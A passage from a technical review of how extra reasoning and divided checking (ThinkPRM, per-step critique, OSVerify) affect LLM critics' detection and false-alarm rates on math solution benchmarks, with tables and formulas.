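Before fine-tuning, many of the models' critiques gave no usable verdict. Some models started solving the problem themselves and then gave their decision in the wrong format. Others got stuck in a loop or kept trying new approaches until they ran out of tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict on 13.3% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 18.6% of the Omni-MATH ones. Its wrong critiques were often among its longest.

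To build the training set, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, write critiques of solutions from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions with a human label on every step. They kept a critique only if it gave a readable verdict on every step, all its verdicts matched the human labels, and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They then deleted anything after the last verdict. The final set had 1,000 critiques, averaging 1,037 tokens each, with about 8,000 step labels in total. The process reward model they used for comparison was trained on 712,000 labels.

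The training examples therefore showed the model how to check each step, reach a verdict and stop. When the researchers kept critiques whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, and ignored the labels for the other steps, the critic was worse despite having about twice as many training examples. They measured this by how well a small critic guided another model's search for answers, so it is only indirect evidence about error detection.

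The table gives whole-solution F1 on the OlympiadBench solutions, without any forced continuation.

| Critic's base model | F1 before | No usable verdict before | F1 after | No usable verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

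Part of the improvement probably comes from the critics finishing their critiques. The 14B model's F1 rose by 14.5 points while its share of unusable verdicts fell by 11 points. But QwQ gained 22.5 points even though its share of unusable verdicts nearly doubled, so at least for that model, the fine-tuning must have improved the verdicts themselves.

This may also explain why ThinkPRM handles forced continuation better. Its critiques usually end within 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so a phrase such as "Let me double check" starts a new check of a finished critique. Adding the same phrase to a critique that is already repeating itself may prolong the loop. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

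The scoring may also have favoured ThinkPRM. In their scaling experiments, the researchers capped its output at 8,192 tokens, then added the question "Is the solution correct?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This gave even unfinished critiques a score. They describe no such step for the ordinary model, so some of ThinkPRM's lead under forced continuation could come from how they extracted the verdict.

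### Raising the cap on a reward model

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) directly tests thinking caps, but on a different kind of judging, in which a model reads a question and two responses and chooses the better one, with no ties allowed. The researchers trained their models by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs of responses, with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. They tested models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

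If a model was still thinking when it reached the cap, the software ended its thinking and allowed it 100 more tokens to give a verdict. The researchers chose 100 because the 32B model had never needed more than that after it finished thinking. Without this second limit, a model could have kept reasoning past the cap in its answer. Higher caps consistently raised accuracy at all three model sizes.

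The researchers also trained models on the same data to choose a response without any reasoning. The comparison shows which cases benefit from thinking.

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | 7B, no reasoning | 7B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Hard chat questions | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
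| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Most of the benefit is on reasoning questions. The 7B model did worse on safety when it reasoned, and the 32B model did worse on hard chat questions. The overall score can therefore rise even when thinking makes judgements worse in some categories.

It is unclear how far these results apply to critics that look for errors. A model that chooses between two responses only needs to decide which is better, and guessing gives the right answer half the time. It can't reject both, so it has no false-alarm rate, and it doesn't have to say where the error is. The reasoning questions are closest to a critic's task, but even there a model can succeed by picking the response that looks more plausible.

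The results are compatible with ThinkPRM's because a higher cap let the reward models finish reasoning that a lower cap would have cut short, whereas forced continuation made critics keep reasoning when they would have stopped. Training had also made the 32B reward model check its own work more often. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 63.3% of its outputs, compared with 52.8% for the model it started from. A model that already checks its work may benefit less when an operator adds such phrases.

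### How forced thinking affects problem solving

The clearest evidence that forced thinking can do harm comes from models solving problems. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. Whenever a model was about to stop thinking, the software added "Wait" to make it continue, up to a total of 32,000 tokens.

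On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the 1.5B model normally used 385 thinking tokens and answered 82.2% correctly. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and on the harder problem sets. On the competition problems of MATH-500, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 83.2% without forcing. It rose by 1.5 points as thinking increased from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens, then fell to 78.3% at 16,109 tokens.

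Ghosal and colleagues argue that extra thinking makes a model's answers more random. They sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens.

They illustrate why this could first help and then hurt with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve, and the reward follows another bell curve centred on the best answer. If d is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and V is the sum of their variances, then:

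expected reward = (1 ÷ √(2πV)) × exp(−d² ÷ 2V)

Expected reward is highest when V, the variation in the model's answers, equals d², where d is the distance between its typical answer and the best one. When d is large, more variation helps at first because some answers land closer to the best one. Once V exceeds d², the answers are spread so widely that few land near it. When d is zero, any variation lowers expected reward.

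On this basis, Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains largely an illusion. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for the decline. Entropy and accuracy changed together, but this doesn't show that randomness caused the early gains. Possible answers to a mathematics problem aren't arranged on a line around the right one, so a more random model would rarely find the right answer by accident. Some of the gain from 82.2% to 87.3% could come from the model detecting real mistakes.

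### Whether critics decline in the same way

Critics can also get worse with more thinking, as the ordinary model in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment did. DeepSeek trained both that model's family and the models that Ghosal and colleagues tested, so the similarity is not surprising. But the decline does not seem inevitable. In *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5B problem-solving model trained in the usual way stopped improving once it thought for longer than it had in training. The same model kept improving when trained to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software cleared the model's working text and kept only the problem, the opening of the first chunk and the last part of the most recent one. Training also made the difference for ThinkPRM, which suggests that how well a model handles extra thinking depends heavily on its training.

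Randomness would also affect critics differently from solvers, because a whole-solution verdict has only two possible values and a random one has an even chance of being right. Suppose a hypothetical critic detects 20% of flawed solutions and raises false alarms on 5% of correct ones. If extra thinking turned half of its verdicts into coin flips, its detection rate would rise to 35% and its false-alarm rate to 27.5%. Its F1, calculated as on ProcessBench but for whole-solution verdicts, would rise from 33.0 to 47.2, even though the critic had learned nothing more about any solution.

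An experiment could therefore show a lenient critic improving with extra thinking even if its verdicts had only become more random. Scoring whether the critic locates the error makes this less likely, because a random guess at the first wrong step of a long solution is usually wrong. Reporting the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate also makes the problem visible. Without these checks, a rise in a critic's F1 under forced continuation is weak evidence that it has become better at finding errors.

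### Marginal gain per thousand tokens

The return on extra thinking is easier to compare between experiments as a marginal gain, the change in score for each additional thousand thinking tokens:

marginal gain = (new score − old score) ÷ (new tokens − old tokens) × 1,000

For the 1.5B solver on GSM8K, the gain over the first interval is (87.3 − 82.2) ÷ (1,100 − 385) × 1,000, or about 7.1 points per thousand tokens. The loss over the second interval is (87.3 − 70.3) ÷ (15,980 − 1,100) × 1,000, or about 1.1 points per thousand tokens.

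The same calculation works for the critics in the previous section, but it is rougher because their token counts are medians or approximate averages, and higher effort also changed how the code reviewers used their tools. All the critic scores are for verdicts on whole solutions.

| Model and score | Thinking tokens | Change in score (points) | Marginal gain per 1,000 tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
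| 1.5B solver, correct answers | 385 to 1,100 | +5.1 | +7.1 | Ghosal and colleagues |
| 1.5B solver, correct answers | 1,100 to 15,980 | −17.0 | −1.1 | Ghosal and colleagues |
| Opus 5.5, detection rate | 216 to 598 | +20.0 | +52 | Shen and colleagues |
| Opus 5.5, detection rate | 598 to 1,068 | +1.8 | +3.9 | Shen and colleagues |
| Haiku 5.5, detection rate | 756 to 1,268.5 | +14.5 | +28 | Shen and colleagues |
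| Haiku 5.5, detection rate | 1,268.5 to 4,063 | +12.7 | +4.6 | Shen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement with human graders | 2,400 to 10,400 | 0 | 0 | Grayzel |

The critics' marginal gains shrink quickly, but none is negative in these intervals. Haiku used more than five times as many extra tokens in its second interval as in its first, for a slightly smaller gain.

The result also depends on which score goes into the formula. If the score is the average of Haiku's detection rate and its accuracy on correct patches, which accounts for its extra false alarms at medium effort, the marginal gain is only 0.2 points per thousand tokens in the first interval but 3.8 in the second. An operator who looked only at the first interval would have stopped too soon.

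A single average over the whole range can mislead in a similar way. Muennighoff and colleagues measure how well a method scales by the average slope of its accuracy curve. The two slopes for the 1.5B solver average +3.0 points per thousand tokens, even though its accuracy fell 11.9 points from start to finish. Reporting a separate slope for each interval avoids this, but three points on the curve are too few to show exactly where accuracy peaked.

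Generating a thousand tokens also takes more computation late in a long critique than early on, because the model has to process more of its own earlier thinking. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that total computation grows with the square of the thinking length for standard models, but only in proportion to the length for models that think in fixed-size chunks. An operator who pays a flat price per token would not see this difference, but for one who runs the critic on their own hardware, the return on computation would fall faster than the return per token.

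## Dividing the work: one critique per step, and proposing errors before checking them

Forced continuation uses extra tokens to lengthen one critique. An operator can instead use them for several shorter critiques that each answer a narrower question. Per-step critique and OSVerify, the two-stage method from Nie and colleagues, both work this way.

### One critique per step

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests per-step critique on ProcessBench. In each call, the critic receives the problem, the earlier steps and the step it has to judge, and answers 1 if that step is correct or 0 if it isn't. The prompt tells the critic not to solve the problem and to ignore whether the step is useful. The software takes the earliest step marked 0 as the first wrong step, or treats the solution as correct if no step is marked 0.

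Checking the van solution from the first section one step at a time would take four calls. In the second call, the critic sees the problem and steps 1 and 2, and only has to decide whether the return drive takes 4 hours. A critic that reads all four steps at once could overlook that line, but a per-step critic has to judge it. Kim and colleagues expected per-step critiques to make the checking more thorough. They also avoid having to judge every step in one critique, which can take more text than a reasoning model can handle.

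They compared per-step critique with a single critique of the whole solution, a majority vote over eight whole-solution critiques, and a combination in which the critic judges each step several times and votes on it. All scores below are ProcessBench F1 for step-level verdicts, averaged over the four problem sources.

| Critic | One critique | Vote over eight | One critique per step | Per step, with votes |
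|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.0 | not run | 60.0 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.8 | not run | 22.1 | not run |

Per-step critique beat the vote by 0.8 to 3.9 points for all four reasoning models. Models that started lower generally gained more from it over a single critique. QwQ-32B-Preview gained 24.4 points and the 7B model gained 10.3, while the two strongest critics gained 3.1 and 4.8. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no long thinking phase, gained 15.0. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which started lowest but gained only 7.3 points.

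Dividing the work also let general-purpose models compete with specialised ones. The best process reward model in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. The 32B DeepSeek model, which was not trained as a critic, narrowly beat that score with per-step critique and beat it by 4.5 points with voting added. The stronger o1-mini still did better with only one critique per solution, scoring 87.9 in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

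### Calls matched, tokens not counted

ProcessBench solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so per-step critique needs about that many calls per solution, compared with 8 for the vote. Kim and colleagues treat the two budgets as similar. The combined design, with eight critiques of every step, would need about 60 calls per solution, so its higher score came with a much larger budget.

Per-step critique and the vote used the same number of calls but not necessarily the same number of tokens, and the researchers give no token counts for this experiment. A critique of one step is probably shorter than a critique of a whole solution. If so, per-step critique did better with fewer tokens, and the comparison understates its advantage. But a reasoning model may also work through much of the problem again in every call, despite the instruction not to, and so use more tokens. With the 32B DeepSeek model,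 per-step critique led the vote by only 0.8 points, which a modest difference in tokens could explain. Its leads of 3.9 and 3.8 points with the two weaker models are harder to explain that way.

To judge a solution of N steps, a per-step critic reads 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1) ÷ 2 steps in total, because each call repeats the earlier steps. A critic that critiques the whole solution eight times reads 8N steps. For an 8-step solution, the totals are 36 and 64. They are equal at 15 steps, and above that the per-step critic reads more.

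The average also hides differences between solutions. A vote of eight uses eight calls whatever the solution's length, while per-step critique uses four calls on a four-step solution and fifteen on a fifteen-step one. Longer solutions therefore get more reasoning, which is useful because there is more to check. But *VeryTrace* (2026), which also checks reasoning step by step, notes that its number of calls grows in proportion to the number of steps, and that this can take a lot of compute when a solution is extremely long or goes through several rounds of checking and revision.

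An operator who needs only the first wrong step could run the calls in order and stop at the first objection. This would save calls on flawed solutions, especially those with early errors, but it would be slower than running independent calls in parallel.

### Easy problems and rejected answers

Kim and colleagues write that a critic's performance "improves monotonically" with the number of reasoning tokens, which means that more reasoning never makes it worse. Each model's average score does rise from one design to the next. But the averages don't show what happens on easy problems, where the scores of the 32B DeepSeek model, for example, follow a different pattern.

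| Source of the problems | One critique | Vote over eight | One critique per step | Per step, with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 83.9 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 86.6 |
| MATH (competition) | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 85.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.9 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 67.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 80.3 |

Per-step critique helped more as the problems got harder, with gains of 4.1, 4.6 and 7.3 points on the last three sources. On GSM8K, it lowered the score by 3.6 points, and the vote lowered it by 1.7. The larger drop is about 14 of the 400 GSM8K solutions, so it could be chance, and the other three reasoning models all gained on GSM8K from per-step critique. But QwQ-32B-Preview also scored lower on GSM8K with votes on every step (86.8) than with a vote over eight critiques of the whole solution (88.0), even though voting on every step took several times as many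 calls.

One plausible reason is that a critic already does well on easy problems, so extra checks have few errors left to find, and each one is another chance to reject a correct step. *Adaptive Reasoning Executor* (2025) suggests something similar. In its system, a large model judges a small model's work. Judging step by step was slightly more accurate on average but used more tokens. When the large model also received the steps that had passed, accuracy fell on simple problems, which the paper attributes partly to errors introduced by the redundant reasoning.

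Kim and colleagues' ProcessBench scores don't separate missed errors from false alarms, but another of their experiments does. They had critics judge solutions to problems with known answers, first with one critique of the whole solution and then with a critique of each step, and averaged the step scores. The shares below are calculated from the counts they report and are for verdicts on whole solutions.

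| Critic | How it judged | Right answers it rejected | Wrong answers it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Whole solution | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Per step | 44% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Whole solution | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Per step | 32% | 10% |

Per-step critique cut the miss rate by almost half and roughly tripled the rejections of solutions with a right answer. Not all of those rejections are false alarms, because a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. The researchers read 90 solutions that had a right answer but contained a step the 7B critic had marked wrong. The step did contain an error in 40 of them, and 8 of those 40 corrected the error later. A per-step critic can't detect these corrections because it doesn't see later steps.

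The other 50 objections were mistaken. In 21 cases, the critic rejected sound reasoning. In 17, it rejected a step that only restated the problem or announced a plan, such as naming the terms of a sequence. The remaining 12 came from the way the software had divided the solution. In one, two equations had run together into a single false one. Per-step critique therefore depends on a sensible division into steps, which ProcessBench provides but ordinary solutions may lack. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers used another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to divide the solutions into steps.

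Since whole-solution and per-step critiques make different mistakes, Kim and colleagues also combined them. They had each critic choose the best of eight candidate solutions. The 32B critic chose a right answer 51.1% of the time with whole-solution critiques, 50.3% with per-step critiques and 52.0% with the average of the two scores. Running per-step critiques only on candidates that the whole-solution critique had scored above 0.99 gave 52.1%, with far fewer calls than running them on every candidate. The differences are small, but the 7B critic produced the same pattern.

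### Blocks that can stand alone

A per-step critic still has to read everything that came before the step. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to remove that need by first having a model rewrite the proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The critic then checks whether each block's argument supports its conclusion, assuming the other blocks it relies on are correct.

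In the van example, one block would have the premises that the return road is 120 km long and the van drives at 40 km/h, and the conclusion that the drive takes 4 hours. That block fails because 120 ÷ 40 is 3. The last block would take the 6-hour total as given, and it passes because 240 ÷ 6 is 40, so the critic blames only the block where the error occurs.

Stating each conclusion exactly also makes it easier to notice when a proof misuses one. In a proof for a 2024 olympiad problem, an early lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim, so the critic rejected the later block.

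The translation is a risk because the model might fix an error in the original or add a new one. Another call can compare the translation with the original and correct any differences. A final call, the calibrator, reviews all the objections and selects those serious enough to count. Its instructions set how strict it is, so the operator can have it ignore typos in one use and count them in another.

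Barkallah and colleagues ran the procedure up to eight times with GPT-5.4 mini and counted a step as wrong if any run objected to it. On *Hard2Verify*, which has a label for every step, this found around 90% of the wrong steps, about the same as ordinary critiques repeated equally often, but it flagged fewer sound steps. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged, it found significantly more of the errors than ordinary critiques did. The researchers plot these results against the number of runs, but one run of their method takes a translation, a call for every block and a calibration, while an ordinary run takes one call, so some of the advantage may come from a larger budget.

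The paper predicts that short inputs will help because models often perform worse as their input gets longer. It also shows that, if the blocks are short and refer to few others, a longer proof requires more checks but not necessarily a longer input for each one.

### OSVerify's four stages

Nie and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that a critic may raise spurious objections when it can't see the context of a step. Their method, OSVerify, shows the critic the full problem and solution in every search and every check, and only directs its attention to one part. It works in four stages:

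1. **Split.** A model cuts the solution into two parts at a sensible boundary, then cuts each part again, unless it judges that a part is too small to divide. Two rounds of cutting produce up to seven pieces, counting the whole solution and the two halves.
2. **Propose.** For each piece, the model lists possible errors. It must quote the suspect passage, explain what is wrong with it and explain how that would invalidate the solution. The list can be empty. The software merges identical proposals.
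3. **Validate.** A separate call takes one proposed error and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial, where substantial means serious enough to reject the solution. The main experiments repeat this 16 times for every proposed error.
4. **Decide.** Each proposed error gets a score, the share of its 16 checks that called it substantial. The solution takes the highest score of any of its errors, and OSVerify rejects it if that score reaches a threshold.

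Suppose the model proposes two errors in the van solution: that 120 ÷ 40 should be 3, and that the average speed should be the mean of 60 and 40. The second proposal is mistaken. If all 16 checks confirm the first and 1 confirms the second, their scores are 1.00 and 0.06. The solution's score is 1.00, so OSVerify rejects it for the right reason, and the mistaken proposal does no harm. If a correct solution received only the mistaken proposal, its score would be 0.06 and it would pass.

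The two tasks have opposing instructions. The prompt for proposing errors encourages the model to flag an important step if its justification is missing, while the prompt for validating them tells it that wrongly rejecting a solution is worse than missing an error. An ordinary critic has to balance both concerns in one critique.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm limit

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote, in which the critic judged the whole solution many times and rejected it if the share of rejections reached a threshold. For each method, they chose the threshold that detected the most flawed solutions within a fixed false-alarm limit. All their scores are for verdicts on whole solutions.

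The clearest comparison uses Putnam100, a set of 58 flawed and 50 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam university competition, with GPT-OSS-120B as the critic. At a limit of 5%, a method may reject at most 2 of the 50 valid solutions. With about 128,000 tokens per solution, the results were:

| Method | Flawed solutions detected (of 58) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the whole solution | 24 | 41.4% |
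| OSVerify | 50 | 86.2% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 55 | 94.8% |

Unlike the comparison by Kim and colleagues, this one matches the methods by approximate token count. The budget includes the input and output of every stage but not the validator's training. OSVerify did at least as well as the vote at every plotted budget, from 30,000 tokens per solution upwards.

A larger budget would probably not have helped the vote. When the researchers increased it from 16 to 64 judgements per solution, the vote's detection rate fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and stayed at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research-level problems. More votes give a better estimate of how often the critic would reject a solution, but they don't change that rate.

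The difference matters a great deal if human experts have to read whatever passes. Nie and colleagues derive the number of solutions an expert reads for each valid one found. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, D the detection rate and A the false-alarm rate, then:

reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − D) ÷ (p(1 − A))

Suppose 5% of candidate solutions are valid and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Without a critic, an expert reads 20 solutions on average to find a valid one. If the Putnam100 detection rates carried over, the expert would read about 12.7 after the vote, 3.8 after OSVerify, and 2.0 after OSVerify with the trained validator.

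The main results use other test sets and a second critic. The vote uses 16 judgements per solution, and OSVerify uses 16 per proposed error. These detection rates are also at a 5% false-alarm limit, but the token budgets are not matched.

| Test set | Critic | Vote | OSVerify | With trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-OSS-120B | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
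| FirstProof-Eval | GPT-OSS-120B | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Putnam100 | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | not run |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | not run |
| FirstProof-Eval | GPT-5 mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | not run |

OSVerify's 70.4% on Putnam100 is well below the 86.2% in the matched-token comparison. The 86.2% is the best result from many combinations of splitting depth and number of checks, so it is probably optimistic. The vote's figure is also its best within the budget, but the vote had only one setting to adjust.

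Nie and colleagues trained the validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. To label errors in flawed solutions, they used a model that could see a reference answer, and kept only errors that the model judged substantial at least three times out of five. Without this check on the labels, the trained validator's detection rate on Putnam100 was 84.8% instead of 89.6%. Much of the training material came from other Putnam problems, which may be why the improvement was largest there. On Hard2Verify, training brought no gain because the untrained validator already confirmed an error in nearly every flawed solution where the search had found a real one, and it can't catch errors the search misses.

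### Where the tokens go

For 200 solutions from Hard2Verify, with two rounds of splitting, the researchers estimated the cost of each stage with GPT-OSS-120B.

| Stage | Requests per solution | Tokens per solution | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 22.6 | 51,700 | 28% |
| Propose | 6.0 | 43,700 | 23% |
| Validate, 16 times per error | 3.4 | 91,600 | 49% |

The total is about 187,000 tokens. The critic proposed an average of 3.4 errors per solution, and the validator judged each one 16 times, or about 54 judgements per solution. The table counts the prompt only once for each error's 16 judgements. A provider that charged for the prompt every time would bill for about 233,000 more input tokens per solution. Splitting solutions cost more than searching them for errors, so an operator could probably save money by dividing them at their existing step boundaries, though the researchers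 did not test this.

Most of the benefit from splitting came from the first two rounds. Extra checks helped mainly under the strictest false-alarm limit. On FirstProof-Eval, increasing the checks per error from 10 to 30 raised GPT-OSS-120B's detection from 38.7% to 56.5% at a 0% limit, while a few checks were usually enough at a 10% limit.

### Why a named error is easier to check

A critic looking for errors has to consider every way each step could be wrong, while a critic checking a named error has only one claim to test. Almost any model can reliably say whether 120 ÷ 40 is 4, but a model asked to find whatever is wrong with the van solution may overlook step 2. Nie and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often failed to locate errors that they could correct once they knew the location.

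They also tested the idea directly on FirstProof-Eval, with GPT-OSS-120B judging each item 15 times. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The critic's AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

The two figures cover different items with different labels, so the gap between them is not a clean measure of how much easier checking is. The 0.68 is for 94 solutions with human labels, while the 0.90 is for proposed errors, with GPT-6 Astra deciding which were substantial. Some proposed errors may be obviously wrong and easy to dismiss, and two models may agree with each other more than either would with a human expert. The 0.90 also leaves out errors that no call proposed. The detection rates at matched token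 budgets are better evidence for the method because they cover the same solutions and count the errors that were never proposed.

Validation also helped critics that find errors in other ways. Nie and colleagues applied it to the objections from Barkallah and colleagues' block method on Hard2Verify. At a 5% false-alarm limit, detection rose from 89.6% with a vote to 94.4% with validation, and at a 0% limit it rose from 0% to 92.6%. With objections from a debate between several copies of a model, detection rose from 78.8% to 84.6% at the 5% limit. These results make it less likely that OSVerify's advantage comes only from how it splits solutions.

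### How far the OSVerify results carry

The researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for testing. An operator can't do this with new work, so the results make both methods look better than they would in practice. In a further test, the researchers set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, using a procedure designed to keep the false-alarm rate under the limit with 90% confidence.

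| False-alarm limit | Method | Flawed solutions detected (of 58) | Valid solutions rejected (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Vote | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | OSVerify | 45 | 2 |
| 10% | Vote | 17 | 1 |
| 10% | OSVerify | 47 | 3 |

OSVerify detected 77.6% at the 5% limit, less than 86.2% but far more than the vote, which detected nothing. The vote failed because the critic had rejected at least two of the 100 valid solutions in all 16 judgements, so repeating the judgement didn't correct those mistakes. To stay under the limit, the procedure set a threshold above 16 votes, which no solution can reach.

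The results are much less stable at a 0% false-alarm limit, where a single valid solution with a high score can set the threshold. With GPT-5 mini, OSVerify's average detection rate was 72.1% on Putnam100, with a standard deviation of 21.9 points, and 33.9% on FirstProof-Eval, with a standard deviation of 25.5. With GPT-OSS-120B and no training, it detected nothing on Putnam100, because some valid solution always scored as high as the worst flawed ones. These standard deviations come from resampling the recorded judgements of the same solutions, so they exclude the variation that new solutions would add. A critic that raises no false alarms on 50 valid solutions could also plausibly have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

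The way Putnam100 was built may also help the critics. Its valid solutions are official ones from the competition's archive, while models wrote all the flawed ones. A critic could tell the two groups apart partly by style, and the results don't show how often it would reject a valid proof written by a model. The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to pick out the flawed solutions before human experts confirmed them, so the set excludes errors that GPT-5.5 overlooked. Hard2Verify avoids the difference in style because models wrote all of its solutions, and OSVerify's advantage over the vote was smaller there with both critics.

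Nie and colleagues used weak critics to imitate research problems that are too hard for the model judging them, so the gains may be smaller for a critic that can solve the problem itself. The Hard2Verify results are consistent with this. GPT-5 mini detected 82.9% with a vote and gained only 2.8 points from OSVerify, while the weaker GPT-OSS-120B gained 15.5.

For stronger models, the evidence consists of case studies. Running on GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI that the researchers gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions held after correction. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, in which twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had found no error. OSVerify then found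 one using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. Shurui Liu helped develop OSVerify and co-wrote the Manin proof. These cases show that the method can find errors that ordinary reviews miss, but without a count of false alarms or a matched token budget, they can't show how much dividing the work contributed.

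## Why more thinking can reject correct steps

Extra reasoning can help a critic find more errors but also make it reject more correct work. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, critics rejected almost three times as many correct answers when they judged every step separately. OSVerify needs its validator because a wider search for errors also produces mistaken and trivial objections. There are several possible causes, some better supported than others.

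### Critiques that never reach a verdict

Khalifa and colleagues compared the lengths of accurate and inaccurate critiques by an untuned 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which they later fine-tuned into ThinkPRM. The critiques covered solutions from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Most accurate critiques were under 3,000 tokens. The lengths of inaccurate ones were spread more evenly, except for a sharp spike at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers capped ThinkPRM's critiques at 8,192 tokens. If the untuned model had the same cap, many critiques in the spike probably reached it before they finished.

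In one of their examples, the problem asks for the value of a continued fraction, in which each denominator contains another fraction, without end. The right value is √2. The critic correctly found an algebra mistake in step 6 of the solution. It then checked the value numerically and got 2.414, which is the value of the first denominator, not of the whole expression. It got stuck in a loop trying to reconcile 2.414 with √2. The extra thinking made the critic lose the error it had already found, though it did not produce a false alarm.

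Scoring software can count a missing verdict as a false alarm, although the two are different failures. Suppose a critic judges 100 flawed and 100 correct solutions. It rejects 60 of the flawed ones, accepts 25 and gives no verdict on 15. It accepts 75 of the correct ones, rejects 10 and gives no verdict on 15. Its score for whole-solution verdicts, calculated as on ProcessBench, depends on how the software counts the 30 unfinished critiques.

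| Treatment of missing verdicts | Flawed solutions detected | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong in both groups | 60.0% | 75.0% | 66.7 |
| Count as rejections | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0 |
| Count as acceptances | 60.0% | 90.0% | 72.0 |
| Leave out | 70.6% | 88.2% | 78.4 |

If missing verdicts count as rejections, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 25%, even though the critic didn't object to any more solutions. Leaving them out gives the best score but hides the problem. Something similar happened in *OSReward*, a study of computer-using agents. When Sun and colleagues turned on thinking for Qwen3-VL-8B, about 6% of the records dropped out. The model's accuracy seemed to rise by 4.6 points, from 77.1% to 81.7%, but the gain was 2.83 points on the records that both runs had judged.

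Software can detect a missing verdict and run the critique again, but a false alarm is harder to handle because it looks like any other objection. Raising the token cap helps a critique that needs more room, but not one stuck in a loop. The untuned model's F1 fell when it was forced to continue past about 16,000 tokens.

### More checks, more chances to object

Under the any-objection rule, a solution has to pass every check. Suppose that a single check wrongly objects to a correct solution with probability a, and that the checks are independent. A correct solution passes one check with probability 1 − a and all n checks with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The rule therefore rejects it with probability:

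false-alarm rate of the rule = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Eight checks with a false-alarm rate of 2% each together reject 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, of correct solutions. At 5% each, they reject 34%. The same formula gives the detection rate if the false-alarm rate is replaced by the chance that one check catches the error. The last column below uses a hypothetical error that each check catches 30% of the time.

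| Checks | False alarms at 2% per check | False alarms at 5% per check | Detection at 30% per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 18.5% | 76.0% |
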